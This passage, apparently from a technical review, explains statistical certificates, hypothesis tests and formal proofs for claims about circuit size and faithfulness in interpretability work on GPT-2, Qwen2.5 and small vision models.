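The best sets of three, and the size of four for GPT-2 small, come from a search among each model's 14 most influential heads. Of thirty small recurrent networks that all computed parity with 100% accuracy, ten needed two hidden units at the 90% threshold, nineteen needed three, and one needed four.

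Some of these size differences reflect small differences in success rate. Raising the threshold from 90% to 91% would add one to the circuit sizes of GPT-2 small and two of the seed models. The contrast between GPT-2 small and the others is more robust, since GPT-2 small's best pair succeeds less than half the time.

Testing every candidate set on a batch of prompts and relying on the best result can also mislead when rates are close to the threshold. In a test by He and colleagues, the threshold was half a percentage point above the true rate of the best set, which made the claim false. Ordinary estimates of this kind supported the claim 38% of the time with 100 prompts and 16% with 2,000, while the certificates never supported it in 3,600 attempts. An error of half a point may not matter in practice, but larger errors also occur. In a recurrent network whose best set was two points below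 the threshold, ordinary estimates supported the false claim 39% of the time with 100 trials per set and 2% with 1,000. Méloux and colleagues warn that relying on unstable estimates can create unjustified confidence in a model's safety.

### One sufficient set, or no smaller one

To certify that at most three heads suffice, an experimenter needs only one set that works. She can compute the evidence for each candidate set separately and average the results. With 470 candidates, a single good set has to reach a ratio of 9,400 instead of 20. Evidence accumulates exponentially, so this takes only about three times as many trials of that set. Multiplying the evidence across candidates is also valid, but it took 5 to 143 times as many trials in the GPT-2 models. Giving each candidate its own confidence bound, corrected for the number of candidates, is more familiar and performed about as well as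 averaging.

Certifying that no smaller set suffices takes much more work, because the experimenter has to rule out every smaller set. Most of them need very few trials each. If a pair of heads succeeded at least 90% of the time, it would fail twice in a row at most 1% of the time, so two failures rule it out. The experimenter doesn't need to correct for the number of pairs, because the certificate can be wrong only if they rule out a pair that does reach 90%, and for any such pair the chance of that is at most 5%.

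The task of recalling a country's capital shows the difference in computation needed. The three models in the table were at least 99.9% accurate, and the threshold is again 90%.

| Model | Trials to certify a sufficient set | Trials to rule out single heads | Trials to rule out pairs | Certified size |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100 | 800 | 114,148 | 3 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 132 | 800 | not needed | 2 |
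| Qwen2.5 3B | 100 | 1,152 | 331,456 | 3 |

### Audits with costs predicted in advance

Those results come from audits of seven instruction-tuned models with 0.36 to 7.6 billion parameters, on three tasks. For each model and task, He and colleagues did the following:

1. They searched for promising sets of heads and estimated their success rates on separate prompts.
2. They recorded the claims they would test, the candidate sets and the predicted number of trials.
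3. They tested each claim on newly drawn prompts until the certificate allowed them to assert it or the budget ran out.
4. They checked each certified set on a further sample.

The audit certified 220 of 223 claims, using between 32 and 45,329 trials for each. The number of trials fell within the predicted range for 89% of the certified claims, more than the 80% the ranges were meant to cover. The three uncertified claims all involved a 98% threshold in the smallest model, where the best sets succeeded 98.0% to 98.1% of the time. For these, 200,000 trials per claim weren't enough to establish such a small difference from the threshold.

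He and colleagues selected claims that the pilot estimates already supported, so the 220 successes show that the certificates can confirm claims that are probably true, using a predictable amount of computation. They don't show that 99% of claims about circuits are true. Each certificate has a 5% error limit, so the guarantee allows up to 11 errors on average among the 220, though every certified set exceeded its threshold in the final check. A certified circuit size combines two or three certificates, so its error limit is 10% or 15%.

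The audits established an exact size at the 90% threshold for only six of the 16 combinations of model and task. For the largest model, the certified range is two to seven heads. Finding the candidates took about 8 million interventions across the search and pilot stages, compared with 335,245 trials for the 220 certificates.

### The scope of a certificate

A certificate covers one kind of intervention, one threshold and one distribution of prompts. The IOI prompts came from twelve sentence templates. If the templates are equally common, a set of heads that always succeeds on eleven and always fails on the twelfth has a success rate of 91.7%. A certificate that the rate exceeds 90% would be correct, but the set would not explain what the model does with the twelfth template.

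Changing the intervention can change whether a claim is true. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) derives confidence bounds for the score of a circuit or simplified model that a researcher has already chosen. One experiment compared a digit classifier with a pruned version that kept 256 of the 512 units in one layer. Asiaee swapped some of those units' activations between images and checked whether the two versions still agreed. They agreed 99% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, and 69% of the time when it had a 50% chance. With the 10% chance, 64 trials were enough to certify agreement above 90%, a claim that is false with the 50% chance.

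Two valid certificates can cover different heads for the same task. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that He and colleagues identified all help suppress the repeated name. The heads that copy the answer to the output aren't in the set, because they keep running during the intervention and can respond to the changed signal. Asiaee instead restored activations from an uncorrupted prompt and certified that three copying heads recover, on average, more than 95% of the model's preference for the right name. Both results can be correct because they concern different interventions and scores. Neither shows that the heads would produce the answer if everything outside them were replaced, which is what the faithfulness score for circuits measures.

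The score can also hide errors. Asiaee's bounds need values between 0 and 1, so any recovery above 100% counts as 100%. If a circuit recovers 150% of the preference on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, the recorded average is 75%, although the true average is 100%. Asiaee states that certification can't establish whether the metric captures the right mechanism, so the choice of target needs a separate argument.

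### Hypothesis tests for published circuits

*High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review, reports no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation of a model is complete or minimal, and calls for multiple-testing methods for circuits. The researchers behind *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* had already proposed three strict tests:

- Equivalence: the circuit and the full model should outperform each other about equally often.
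- Independence: once the circuit is removed, the remaining model's performance should be statistically unrelated to the full model's.
- Minimality: removing any connection from the circuit should matter more than removing a randomly added one.

Two circuits compiled from known programs passed all three tests. A circuit for continuing repeated patterns passed the independence and minimality tests, and one for completing Python documentation passed only the minimality test. The circuits for indirect object identification and the greater-than task failed all three. About half of the greater-than circuit's connections could be removed without making it less faithful.

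Passing these tests is weaker evidence than a certificate, because a circuit passes unless there is strong enough evidence that it fails. The equivalence test allows the circuit to beat the full model on 40% to 60% of prompts. A circuit that truly wins on 70% of prompts should therefore fail, but in a test of ten prompts it would typically win seven. A circuit at the 60% limit would win seven or more in 38% of such tests, so the test wouldn't reject equivalence. The researchers acknowledge that they didn't study how often their equivalence and independence tests miss a real difference. The equivalence test also ignores the size of differences, so a circuit that is negligibly worse on every prompt would fail.

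More flexible tests compare a circuit with random ones. The circuits for indirect object identification and greater-than were significantly more faithful than random circuits containing 90% of the model's connections. When the researchers replaced removed activations with ones from corrupted prompts, removing the entire model did less damage than removing either circuit. This didn't happen when they used zeros instead, and they conclude that damage from removal isn't enough to judge a circuit.

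### Proofs over continuous ranges

*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (Hadad, Katz and Bassan, 2026) uses neural network verification, which also supplied guaranteed bounds on Shapley values, to prove that a circuit's output stays close to the full model's for every input in a continuous region. The method feeds the same input to the network and to a copy restricted to the circuit, then computes limits on how far the two outputs can differ. In the table, size is the average number of neurons or image filters in a circuit, and robustness is the share of circuits that stay within the permitted difference throughout the region.

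| Data set | Size, tested on samples | Robustness | Size, proved | Robustness | Time for proof |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% | 50 minutes |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% | 10 minutes |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% | 17 minutes |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% | 3 minutes |

The sampling-based searches took less than a second. The method keeps only circuits it can prove robust, so the 100% figures are guaranteed. The more informative result is that these circuits are only slightly larger. A similar procedure covers every replacement activation that inputs from a chosen region can produce.

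If adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, Hadad and colleagues can also prove that no smaller circuit would work. In the earlier example, A and B are redundant and C adds a little output of its own. If the permitted error is small, removing C breaks the behaviour, and so does removing A and B together. Every faithful circuit must therefore contain C and at least one of A and B, so it has at least two components. For larger networks, the method collects many sets whose removal breaks the behaviour, then finds the smallest group of components that includes at least one from each set.

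Unlike a certificate based on sampled prompts, this proof has no probability of error. But it covers only the chosen regions, and current verification tools limit it to small vision models. The certificates in He et al. require only a record of successes and failures, so they work on language models with billions of parameters.

*Certified Circuits* (2026) instead guarantees that the choice of each component will stay the same under a limited number of changes to the data used to find the circuit. This addresses the instability of circuit searches but not their accuracy.
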